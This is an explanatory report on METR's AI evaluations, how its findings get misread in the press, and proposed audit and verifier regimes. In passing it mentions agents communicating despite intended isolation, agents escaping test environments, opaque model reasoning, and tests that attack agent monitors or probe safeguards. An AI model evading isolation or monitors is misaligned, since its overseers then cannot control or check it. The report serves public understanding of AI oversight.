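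Rules about permissions would still depend on measurement, though of different things. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate even though the company had meant to isolate them. Somebody has to test whether the barriers and the monitoring work. Painter told the senators that agents now do so much so quickly that companies often have to rely on other AI systems to supervise them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the same hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a way that people could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable solution. A law that required companies to monitor their agents would achieve little if the monitors couldn't follow what the agents were doing.

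Internal company records would be the best evidence of whether evaluators restrain companies. They might show that an outside finding delayed a release or led to an expensive safeguard that the company's own safety staff had requested without success, or that executives had set the release date before the evaluators arrived and never reconsidered it. Blumenthal's letter could reveal a little of this, because he asked whether OpenAI had rejected any of its safety committee's recommendations and what role the committee had played in the work with outside auditors. Comparing companies that give evaluators access with those that don't would be weaker evidence, because the willing companies were probably more careful to begin with.

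The effect on credibility would be easier to test. Researchers could give legislative staff or business customers the same system card with and without a note that METR had evaluated the model, and ask how safe they thought the model was. They could also vary whether METR's findings were favourable. If METR's name reassured readers even when its findings were unfavourable, the critics would be right that evaluators give companies credibility they haven't earned.

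The hardest test of a company's willingness to listen would come if METR rejected the company's overall conclusion about risk shortly before a release the company badly wanted. This has not yet happened in METR's published reviews of Anthropic.

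## How do findings reach the public, and what gets lost?

METR says on its home page that its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, but few members of the public read its papers. It usually publishes a long paper, a blog post that summarises the paper, and a chart or two. People repost the charts on social media, METR's researchers explain them on podcasts, and journalists describe them to readers who have seen neither the paper nor the blog post.

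Each step shortens the finding, so some qualifications have to be cut. METR (August 2025) wrote that it tries to give the most accurate description possible at every length, from one sentence to a full report. It thought leaving the short versions to others would be worse, because they would know less about the work and might be less careful.

### The time-horizon graph

The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues limited its claims to software and research tasks that a computer can grade. Part of that limit was already less visible in METR's own summary. METR later said that many people had thought it was talking about all tasks, and that it wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. Marcus had already complained, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that social media posts about the paper made claims about tasks in general, which the paper itself never did. None of the posts he had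 seen considered that a graph of software tasks might not apply to the rest of cognition.

Other readers took the graph as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace most workers. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that many people were citing the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study was little guide to AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

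The most natural mistake is probably to read the hours as the AI's own working time. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, said METR had tracked how long AI systems can work before making mistakes. It then used the chart to explain why AI agents were doing the work of highly trained staff at the hedge fund Citadel, although METR's tasks don't include finance. A New York Times profile of METR from April 2026, which also ran as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, explains the method correctly but still introduces the chart by saying that people wanted to know how long agents "could work before getting stuck". It also describes the tasks as ones an agent could complete "reliably", although the agent succeeds only half the time.

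Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, listed many of these errors in his January 2026 note for METR. The table gives common misreadings with the correct reading beside each.

| Common reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| The graph shows how long an AI can work unattended. | The hours are how long the task takes a person. The AI is usually much faster. |
| It covers all jobs. | It covers mostly self-contained software and research tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. |
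| A model with a five-hour horizon can handle anything shorter. | It fails about half the time on tasks of around five hours, and sometimes on much shorter ones. |
| Each point is a precise score. | The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. |
| Doubling the horizon doubles how much work AI can automate. | People may have to step in half as often, but each failure is likely to be more complex and take longer to fix. |
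| A three-year horizon would mean that AI could replace an employee for three years. | Nobody knows what it would mean, because no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a manager or colleague. |

People could have caught some of these errors by comparing the claims with everyday experience. Epoch AI asked why, if AI can do most one-hour tasks, so little one-hour work has disappeared. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and billions of people still write them. Some of this may be because people underuse AI, but Epoch thinks the main reasons are limits on what the systems can do.

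Criticisms of the graph lose their qualifications too. When METR first scored Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the result with some care, noting that the horizon fell to 27 minutes at an 80% success rate and that METR considered the top of the interval likely to be noise. But it also said that the test "only covers 14 samples". The criticism it linked to appears to be the one in *How to game the METR plot*, where 14 is the number of tasks lasting between one and four hours. The whole suite had about 170 tasks, so The Decoder's version is about as wrong as the newsletter's.

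### Who hears the corrections?

METR's staff have tried hard to correct misreadings of the graph. Sydney Von Arx, then on METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into it in "a bunch of ways", as the journalist Derek Thompson noted in his own list of myths about the graph. In its progress report for that winter, METR recommended the MIT Technology Review article to donors as particularly nuanced. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein explained what the horizons mean, and he and Beth Barnes discussed them for more than an hour and a half on another podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk.

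A long conversation can convey uncertainty that a chart leaves out. According to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Barnes said that almost all of the real uncertainty comes from not knowing how well the models' performance carries over to the real world, and only a tiny fraction from statistical noise. The chart's error bars leave out that larger source, so even a reader who checks them will be overconfident. Rein added that the models' training data resembles METR's tasks more than either resembles a random sample of economically useful work.

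Listeners who stay for an hour and a half were probably the least likely to misread the chart. Only paying subscribers can read Thompson's full analysis of the myths and Lee's article on why the chart may soon be obsolete, but anyone can repost the chart for free.

Interviews can also attach new claims to a finding. The Times asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors, would begin that year. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. The profile included both the graph and these personal guesses, which the graph can't support.

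### The developer trial

The graph doesn't show how much faster a programmer works with AI. Kwa's note says that working this out would require knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. METR had measured the overall effect directly in a randomised trial, which it published on 10 July 2025.

According to the abstract of METR's study, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

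Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

METR checked 20 features of the study that might explain the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. It couldn't rule out that the experiment's design contributed to the slowdown, but thought the design was unlikely to be the main cause.

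The result applies to a few developers with only moderate AI experience, who used early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew extremely well. Their familiarity with the projects also makes the slowdown easier to reconcile with the time-horizon graph, which compares AI with contractors who have never seen the project. METR later gave an AI agent a small set of tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's summer 2025 progress report. The graph counts code that passes automatic tests as a success, but a developer who maintains a project needs code that passes review.

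### Choosing a headline

METR's August 2025 post is mainly about how to present this result. Many METR researchers believed that AI was already impressive and advancing quickly, and they worried that people would take the trial as proof that AI tools were useless. They also thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The developers' estimates were far from the measured result, while the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. The estimation error also seemed more likely than the slowdown to hold for other people and later models.

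METR's researchers therefore considered leading with the mistaken estimates and playing down the slowdown. The objection was that if they were overestimating AI, they would be playing down evidence that they were wrong. They could also have published the data and let readers draw their own conclusions, but readers in a hurry would predictably have drawn bad ones.

METR put the slowdown in the title of the main chart because the effect was real and was hard to reconcile with the time-horizon work. It expected many people to see only the chart, so it put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience and the size of the projects. Featuring the slowdown was the right choice, since an evaluator that softens results it doesn't like is not much use. But as a result, the less certain of the two findings became the famous one.

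METR also said in the post that it avoids pursuing clicks when doing so would harm understanding, and that it won't design evaluations that stir strong emotions but mean little. It accepts that it sometimes has less influence as a result.

### What happened to the 19%

Some news outlets described the trial's scope more precisely than others. The links in METR's progress report show that Reuters specified "some experienced software developers" and Ars Technica "open source software developers", while Fortune said AI hampered software developers' productivity without specifying which developers. Language Log pointed out that Claude 4 might or might not give a different result. The Times later wrote that AI sceptics had seized on the study as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype. Enthusiasts had treated METR's time-horizon graph in much the same way, so both sides were citing studies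 from the same small organisation.

By February 2026 the 19% figure was out of date. METR's follow-up study found that newer models did speed developers up, by about 20% according to the Times profile. But the experiment no longer worked well. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to risk working without it, so the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Many developers had also started running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

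METR announced that it would change the design and look for other sources of evidence. In its *Notes*, it tried to estimate an upper limit on the time its technical staff saved by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, based on 5,305 transcripts. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of this effect, and its own trial provides an obvious one. The trial's better-supported conclusion has remained useful to METR, and METR (2026) drew on earlier research of this kind when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May.

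The correction seems to have had much less coverage than the original result. Ten of the 23 press items listed on METR's home page date from the 12 days beginning with the trial's publication. None is dated between 5 February and 17 April 2026, although METR announced the follow-up on 24 February. This is only a rough guide, because METR chooses what to list, and the April profile did mention the new estimate. Still, someone who stopped following the subject in the summer of 2025 would probably remember the finding that AI makes programmers slower.

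### What readers cannot see

With METR's more recent work inside companies, readers may lose information before journalists report on it. Anthropic heavily redacted the November 2026 study of research acceleration, thezvi reports, and even removed the detailed description of what data METR had seen, leaving a summary. METR could tell readers how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether a conclusion depended on that material. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration.

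News reports of the study varied in how much of the remaining detail they included. Infobae gave METR's uncertainty range and its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, with a warning that this estimate was very uncertain. It also told readers that they had to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that METR considered the Anthropic employees' claim of a twelvefold productivity gain very weak evidence. The Indian Express listed the twelvefold gain among its key takeaways, under the heading of a productivity boost. It mentioned that the figure came from informal polls, but readers who skim the list are more likely to remember the figure than its source.

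Private documents are harder to allow for because readers often don't know what they contain. METR's announcement of its Frontier Risk Report, which appears in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, at least mentioned the private reports it had written for the companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material behind its May 2026 verdict on Anthropic, such as the company's internal review and the questions in its staff survey. With this list, readers can at least ask Anthropic for the evidence, though they can't check it themselves.

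The public can't ask about a test it has never heard of. METR lists its published evaluations back to GPT-4 on its website and notes which ones involved the developer. But no such list can include tests that the developer and evaluator agreed to keep quiet, or that ended early because they fell out. If unflattering tests are more likely to go unmentioned, the public record will make companies look safer than they are. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they start, and evaluators could do the same, with a delay when a model's existence is secret.

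### Attention and understanding

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the Times that METR's time-horizon evaluations had been "hugely influential" and had reached well beyond Silicon Valley. The Times profile describes Wall Street investors studying METR's time-horizon chart and chief executives changing strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. It suggests that saying the chart is holding up the global stock market may be only a slight exaggeration. But investors had plenty of other reasons to buy AI shares, including the companies' fast-growing revenue, so the chart's fame is poor evidence that it drove much investment.

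None of this shows that the public understands what METR found. Press profiles and reposts measure attention, and so do complaints about misreading, since the people complaining noticed errors but didn't count them. A fairly cheap survey could test understanding. Researchers could show people the graph, ask what "five hours" refers to, and compare the answers of people who had seen only the graph with the answers of people who had read METR's summary.

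Forecasters have made more serious use of the graph. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, as calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. After METR updated its task suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post subtitled *Now 10x/Year*, argued that the current pace suggested a median of three years to AGI. These forecasters know how METR produces the numbers, but they must add assumptions that METR's data can barely test. One such assumption in the AI Futures Project's model is how much easier or harder each further doubling of the time horizon will be. According to Kwa, changing that number alone can move the arrival of the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050.

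## Could governments, auditing firms or licensed verifiers do the work instead?

Others could in principle do most of METR's work. The main candidates are government institutes, professional auditing firms, government-licensed private verifiers, and the developers' own safety teams. No licensed verifiers are operating yet, but California has passed a law to create something similar, and Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028.

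### Four kinds of provider

The table compares the four on six points. The entries for licensed verifiers are predictions, based mainly on a bill before Congress.

| | Government institute | Auditing firm | Licensed verifier | Company's own team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Whatever legislators grant | Access to the company, where a law requires an audit | Access, and a duty to warn the government | None, though it is already inside |
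| Classified knowledge | Best placed | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Pay and hiring | Public-sector budgets | Many staff, few of them experts on frontier AI | Would compete with developers for experts | Best pay, including shares |
| Speed | Often slow to build new skills | Quick to supply people, slower to train them | Depends on how many get licences | Fastest |
| Freedom to publish | Subject to official secrecy and politics | Subject to redactions | Subject to redactions | Company decides |
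| Main source of pressure | Ministers and budgets | Other business with the company | Need for clients | Release dates and careers |

A government's clearest advantage is its access to classified information. In their memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that some private staff can get security clearances, but that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. Much biological testing measures how well a model explains a method or solves a problem in an experiment, which requires expertise but no classified information. Such information is even less necessary for studying AI agents evading control, METR's main subject, because most knowledge about it comes from AI companies and a few nonprofits.

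Only governments can force a company to cooperate, but they need laws to do it. Britain's institute still has to persuade developers to hand over unreleased models. Thurnherr and colleagues note that public agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build skills in new fields. Few civil services could match METR's salaries, which are close to those at AI companies. A public institute's budget can also shrink, and the memo warns that the institute could become a "single point of failure" if everyone relied on it. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country has more influence over a public institute than over a nonprofit with many donors.

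Auditing firms have large staffs who know how to trace a decision through a company's records, interview employees separately and take formal responsibility for their conclusions. Those skills would help establish whether a company followed its own safety policy, but they are less useful for judging whether the policy would stop a capable AI agent. A firm could hire specialists for that, but conflicts of interest from its other business with AI companies, such as Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, would be harder to resolve.

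A company's own team can work faster and knows its systems better than any outsider, and internal teams will probably keep doing most of the testing, whoever checks it. But they can't provide an outsider's credibility, though they can make their work easier to check, as OpenAI did by asking outside experts to review its gpt-oss experiments.

### Who should develop which test?

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest first asking who can develop a particular test, and then which of them is most suitable. Although developing a test differs slightly from running it, the two are hard to separate because interpreting the result often requires knowing in detail how the test works.

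The memo says it has nine criteria for this choice but numbers only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies them to two tests. The first, one of the memo's own examples, checks whether a model would give detailed instructions for making advanced biological weapons. Its testers have enough access to try hard to get past the model's safeguards. The second test is about loss of control. The memo has no example of that, so the test follows METR's March 2026 test of Anthropic's agent monitoring. The memo doesn't rate the biological test on urgency, cost or ease of checking, so those entries in the table are inferences.

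| Criterion | Biological-weapons test | Loss-of-control test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Very specialised biology | Specialised knowledge of AI agents |
| Sensitivity of the information | May involve classified data | Trade secrets and security details |
| Urgency | High, though other biological tests exist | High, since agents escaped test environments in 2026 |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak for companies, because others would suffer most of it | Also too weak, though an early incident could hurt the company |
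| Access needed | Extensive access to the model | Extensive, including the company's live systems |
| Cost | High if it needs cleared experts | Modest for a pilot, which took one person three weeks |
| Knowledge of the method | Getting past safeguards and bringing out full ability | Attacking monitors as an agent might |
| Ease of checking | Hard, because much of the test would be secret | Easy to confirm a weakness, hard to show there are no others |

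Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should develop this biological test themselves, but the right provider depends on the method, even among tests for biological weapons risk. A study of whether a model helps people work towards a biological weapon using information that is already public needs biologists, but no classified data and little special access to the model. For this kind of study, they want governments to pay several outside groups to develop tests, and perhaps to require companies to develop some that others can verify.

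For the loss-of-control test, a government institute has no obvious advantage. The developer has the access and knowledge to start immediately, but it also has a reason to judge itself leniently. On these criteria, the best choice seems to be an outside specialist working inside the company, which is roughly what METR did. METR could do this only because Anthropic agreed. As a remedy, the memo suggests that public bodies negotiate access on behalf of outside evaluators. A government could then contribute its bargaining power without having to hire the engineers.

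The criteria can also conflict. According to the memo, an urgent test should be developed by whoever can do it fastest, probably the developer in this case, but public bodies should do more when private organisations have the wrong incentives. The memo doesn't weight the criteria, and its contributors don't claim that it can settle every case. Someone who expects a serious accident within months could reasonably accept a company's own test now, while someone who mainly distrusts the company would wait for a better test.

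### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues would have private organisations, commercial or nonprofit, do most of the work, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and agility. They define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

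These audits would cover much more than METR does. Besides misuse and unintended behaviour, auditors would look at information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Few organisations have all this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract parts of the work.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception. An AAL-1 auditor can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. An AAL-3 auditor would make still fewer assumptions. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

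METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic was probably closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because METR interviewed staff and used internal data to answer a question about the whole company. But Anthropic chose what to withhold, and METR had no agreed standard to judge it against.

Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from industries with more experience of auditing. Strict oversight of cars, aircraft and food often began only after a major disaster, and it would be bad to repeat that pattern with AI. Confidentiality is manageable, because companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the testers they hire to break into their systems. Voluntary schemes can penalise careful companies, which pay for audits while their competitors make similar claims at less cost.

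Auditors need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries. It found that government bodies, or private auditors appointed by the government, tended to do more of the work where risks were high and information was sensitive. It also found that too much public involvement might make a regime less efficient.

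Financial auditing is an imperfect model because accountants have detailed rules to check a company against, and last year's accounts don't change, whereas AI systems can change within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit conclusion to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

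### What the rules demand

Some of these ideas are already law, but most of the duties start in 2028 or later.

| Text | Status | Outside assessment | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code for meeting duties under the AI Act | Independent evaluators test models | The duties have applied since August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Annual compliance audit of large developers | 1 January 2028, or later for new ones |
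| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | State recognises qualified verifiers, but nobody has to hire one | State must set the rules by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Became law on 9 September 2026 | AI auditors must register | 1 January 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in mid-September 2026 | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | About a year after enactment for audits, later for verifiers |
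| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal duty |

The EU Code is the only one of these texts under which developers should already be arranging outside tests of their models. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators".

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California's and New York's frontier safety laws don't require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with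 penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect a year before the audits begin.

The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the Act and its own published safety framework, and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm with a few AI specialists might do this well. But the audit mainly checks compliance, so a developer could still pass by faithfully following an inadequate framework.

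Under the Illinois rules described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Accenture's sales partnership with Anthropic fails the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, but it is unclear whether a partnership like that would count as a financial interest under the Illinois rules.

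California's SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the state recognises as qualified to judge the risks of AI systems. The statute, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly makes hiring one optional. Developers still have some reason to do so, because if they are sued over harm from their AI, a court can consider an audit to a recognised standard, though the audit would not settle the case. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission to publish both minimum and more advanced standards, but the final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards.

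From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers to register with the state, which will let the public report auditors' misconduct. The legislature's summaries, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), show that lawmakers weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence rules, presumably because their profession already has similar ones. This could make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market than for small AI nonprofits.

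The White House accord requires the least. A company that signs it still chooses the outsider and decides what to show them, and OpenAI counted even its limited November agreements as fulfilling the accord.

### How a verifier would get a licence

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal law proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, separates two questions that the Illinois law largely combines. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

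METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to the second job, but METR has judged whether risks were low, without weighing them against the product's value. Under the bill, the IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. An IVO might accept a fairly dangerous model if it thought the model would also cure diseases, and there is little reason to expect experts on evaluating AI to be good at estimating that benefit.

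To get a licence, an organisation would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, what corrections it might prescribe and who will do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. IVOs could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for it, so a group like METR could contribute without covering every catastrophic risk. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

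An IVO would have much stronger rights than METR has now. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to security rules narrowly designed to protect confidential business information. The IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, whereas no evaluator's finding can trigger anything like this in the United States today.

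The developer would hire the IVO. The bill lets developers pay their annual compliance auditors as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and California allows its IVOs to accept payment at "reasonable market rates" on the same condition. The Commerce Department would write rules for federal IVOs on conflicts of interest and disclosing their funding sources.

None of this will happen soon. Six House members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could become part of a larger package for a floor vote in December. Even if it becomes law, the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed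 the first one able to take on a client.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for outside audits of catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names Illinois SB 315 among the laws the bill is aimed at. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin, though the federal bill would require similar ones.

### Would verifiers become rubber stamps?

Independent verification organizations would have the same reason to be lenient as any evaluator that wants repeat business, and a developer could choose the one it expected to be least strict.

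Supporters think the licence would discourage this. Fathom wants several verifiers to compete and the government to hold them accountable for real-world outcomes. Under the bill, an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also likes the flexibility of this approach, because Congress would not have to write technical standards into a law that could soon be out of date.

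This penalty would work better for common failures than for rare ones. A restaurant inspector who overlooks dirty kitchens will soon have to explain cases of food poisoning, but an IVO could collect fees for approving weak safeguards for years without a catastrophe. If one then happened, the loss of its licence would be minor compared with the harm. The exemption could also encourage defensive reports that recommend dozens of changes, so that the IVO can show it warned about nearly everything.

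The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence without waiting for a catastrophe if the IVO misled the government about its methods, failed to follow its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. Checking for these problems would take skilled government staff, since reading a six-monthly report is not enough to tell whether the IVO investigated thoroughly. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry.

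Auditors also need reliable records to inspect. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. METR and Redwood had to work with incomplete and false records when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. An IVO with a right to every document would have the same problem if the company had not kept reliable logs.

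Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards, including standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A more direct solution would be for the government to assign an IVO to each developer, much as public authorities appoint private auditors in some other industries, so that the IVO could upset the developer without losing its next contract.

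Strict licensing might leave too few IVOs. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that a handful of assessors could become a bottleneck. The bill requires IVOs only for the largest developers, so start-ups wouldn't have to wait for one. A shortage would also have one advantage, because an IVO with more offers of work than it can accept has less reason to please any one client.

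At least one of the largest companies, OpenAI, supports the bill's requirement for outside assessment, though it has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support is welcome, but a company might also prefer this arrangement to government regulation because it can choose its verifier. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government itself to review the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. His approach would stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier, but the government would have to hire the experts, and a president who wanted a model released quickly could pressure the reviewers.

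## If METR stopped, would others fill the gap?

If METR closed this winter, licensed verifiers and mandatory audits would come too late to replace it. Existing organisations would have to take on its work, and the field is short of people.

How much the world would lose depends on which alternative is considered. A historian might ask what would have happened if nobody had founded METR. A legislator who relies on its reports should ask what would happen if it closed now, and a donor deciding whether to give it another million dollars should ask what it would do without that money. METR may have been nearly indispensable in 2023 but fairly easy to replace today, or the reverse.

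### If METR had never existed

In March 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described METR, which then had 20 employees, as the only safety-testing organisation that had partnered with leading AI companies. The British government had also worked with METR when it began testing models. Barnes told the magazine that she had left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral outsider should develop evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company.

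METR was therefore hard to replace in those years, but its early tests had little direct effect. In a statement that year, METR said nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions.

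The pilots mattered mainly because they let companies get some practice at giving outsiders access, and because METR's staff went on to develop the time horizon measure and help companies write safety policies. Without METR, the British institute would probably have persuaded companies to accept outside testing within a year or two, because it had government backing. It is much less clear that anyone else would have paid hundreds of professionals for their time to find out how long AI test tasks take people.

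METR did not plan to do all this work itself. In its 2024 statement, it said its top priority was the science of evaluations. It wanted to write test protocols that a government, a company's own team or another outsider could run, and said it would be happy to see others enter the field. Whether it expanded its own testing would depend partly on whether governments required access, whether companies cooperated, and how well other evaluators ran the protocols. It also didn't want hiring for testing to detract from its research.

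Barnes described the same plan in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She said METR was prototyping oversight arrangements, and she had imagined that someone else would run the more formal version, with METR perhaps reviewing the quality of other evaluators' tests. But "if no one shows up" and the situation became urgent, METR would try to scale up and do the work itself. By autumn 2026 it had staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to work inside OpenAI, which looks a lot like her fallback plan. Other evaluators have entered the field by now, but they mostly do different work.

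### Staff, money and trust

METR's difficulty hiring suggests that a substitute would also struggle to find staff. Business Standard reported that METR had around 35 employees in the summer of 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes had told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough researchers. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that she would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how AI systems reason internally.

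METR roughly matches the cash AI companies pay, but Barnes told 80,000 Hours that it might have to pay close to ten times as much to compete with their equity. The companies also recruit more aggressively, for example by making offers that expire quickly. Some fairly senior candidates whom METR had hoped would mentor others turned it down because they wanted more senior mentors themselves.

These obstacles have slowed METR's growth without stopping it. Between March and June 2026 it hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. By October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

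METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks that more AI company employees might join METR if there were a settled system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. There may be plenty of candidates, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July warning that development might be outrunning human control. But joining METR could mean giving up shares in a company that is about to go public, which is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

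A rival started from scratch would have the same trouble hiring, without METR's reputation to attract people. But if METR closed, its staff would be looking for work, and Redwood, Apollo or a new nonprofit could hire them. Anthropic might let the six people in its offices continue their work under another name. Closing METR now would therefore be very different from METR never having existed, because its staff already have the experience.

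Whether others could fill the gap would depend a lot on why METR had closed. If it had run out of money, its staff would still have their reputations, and a successor might be working within months. If it had leaked a company's secrets, no company would want to work with the same team again. Even without a scandal, AI companies might hire most of the staff before anyone organised a successor.

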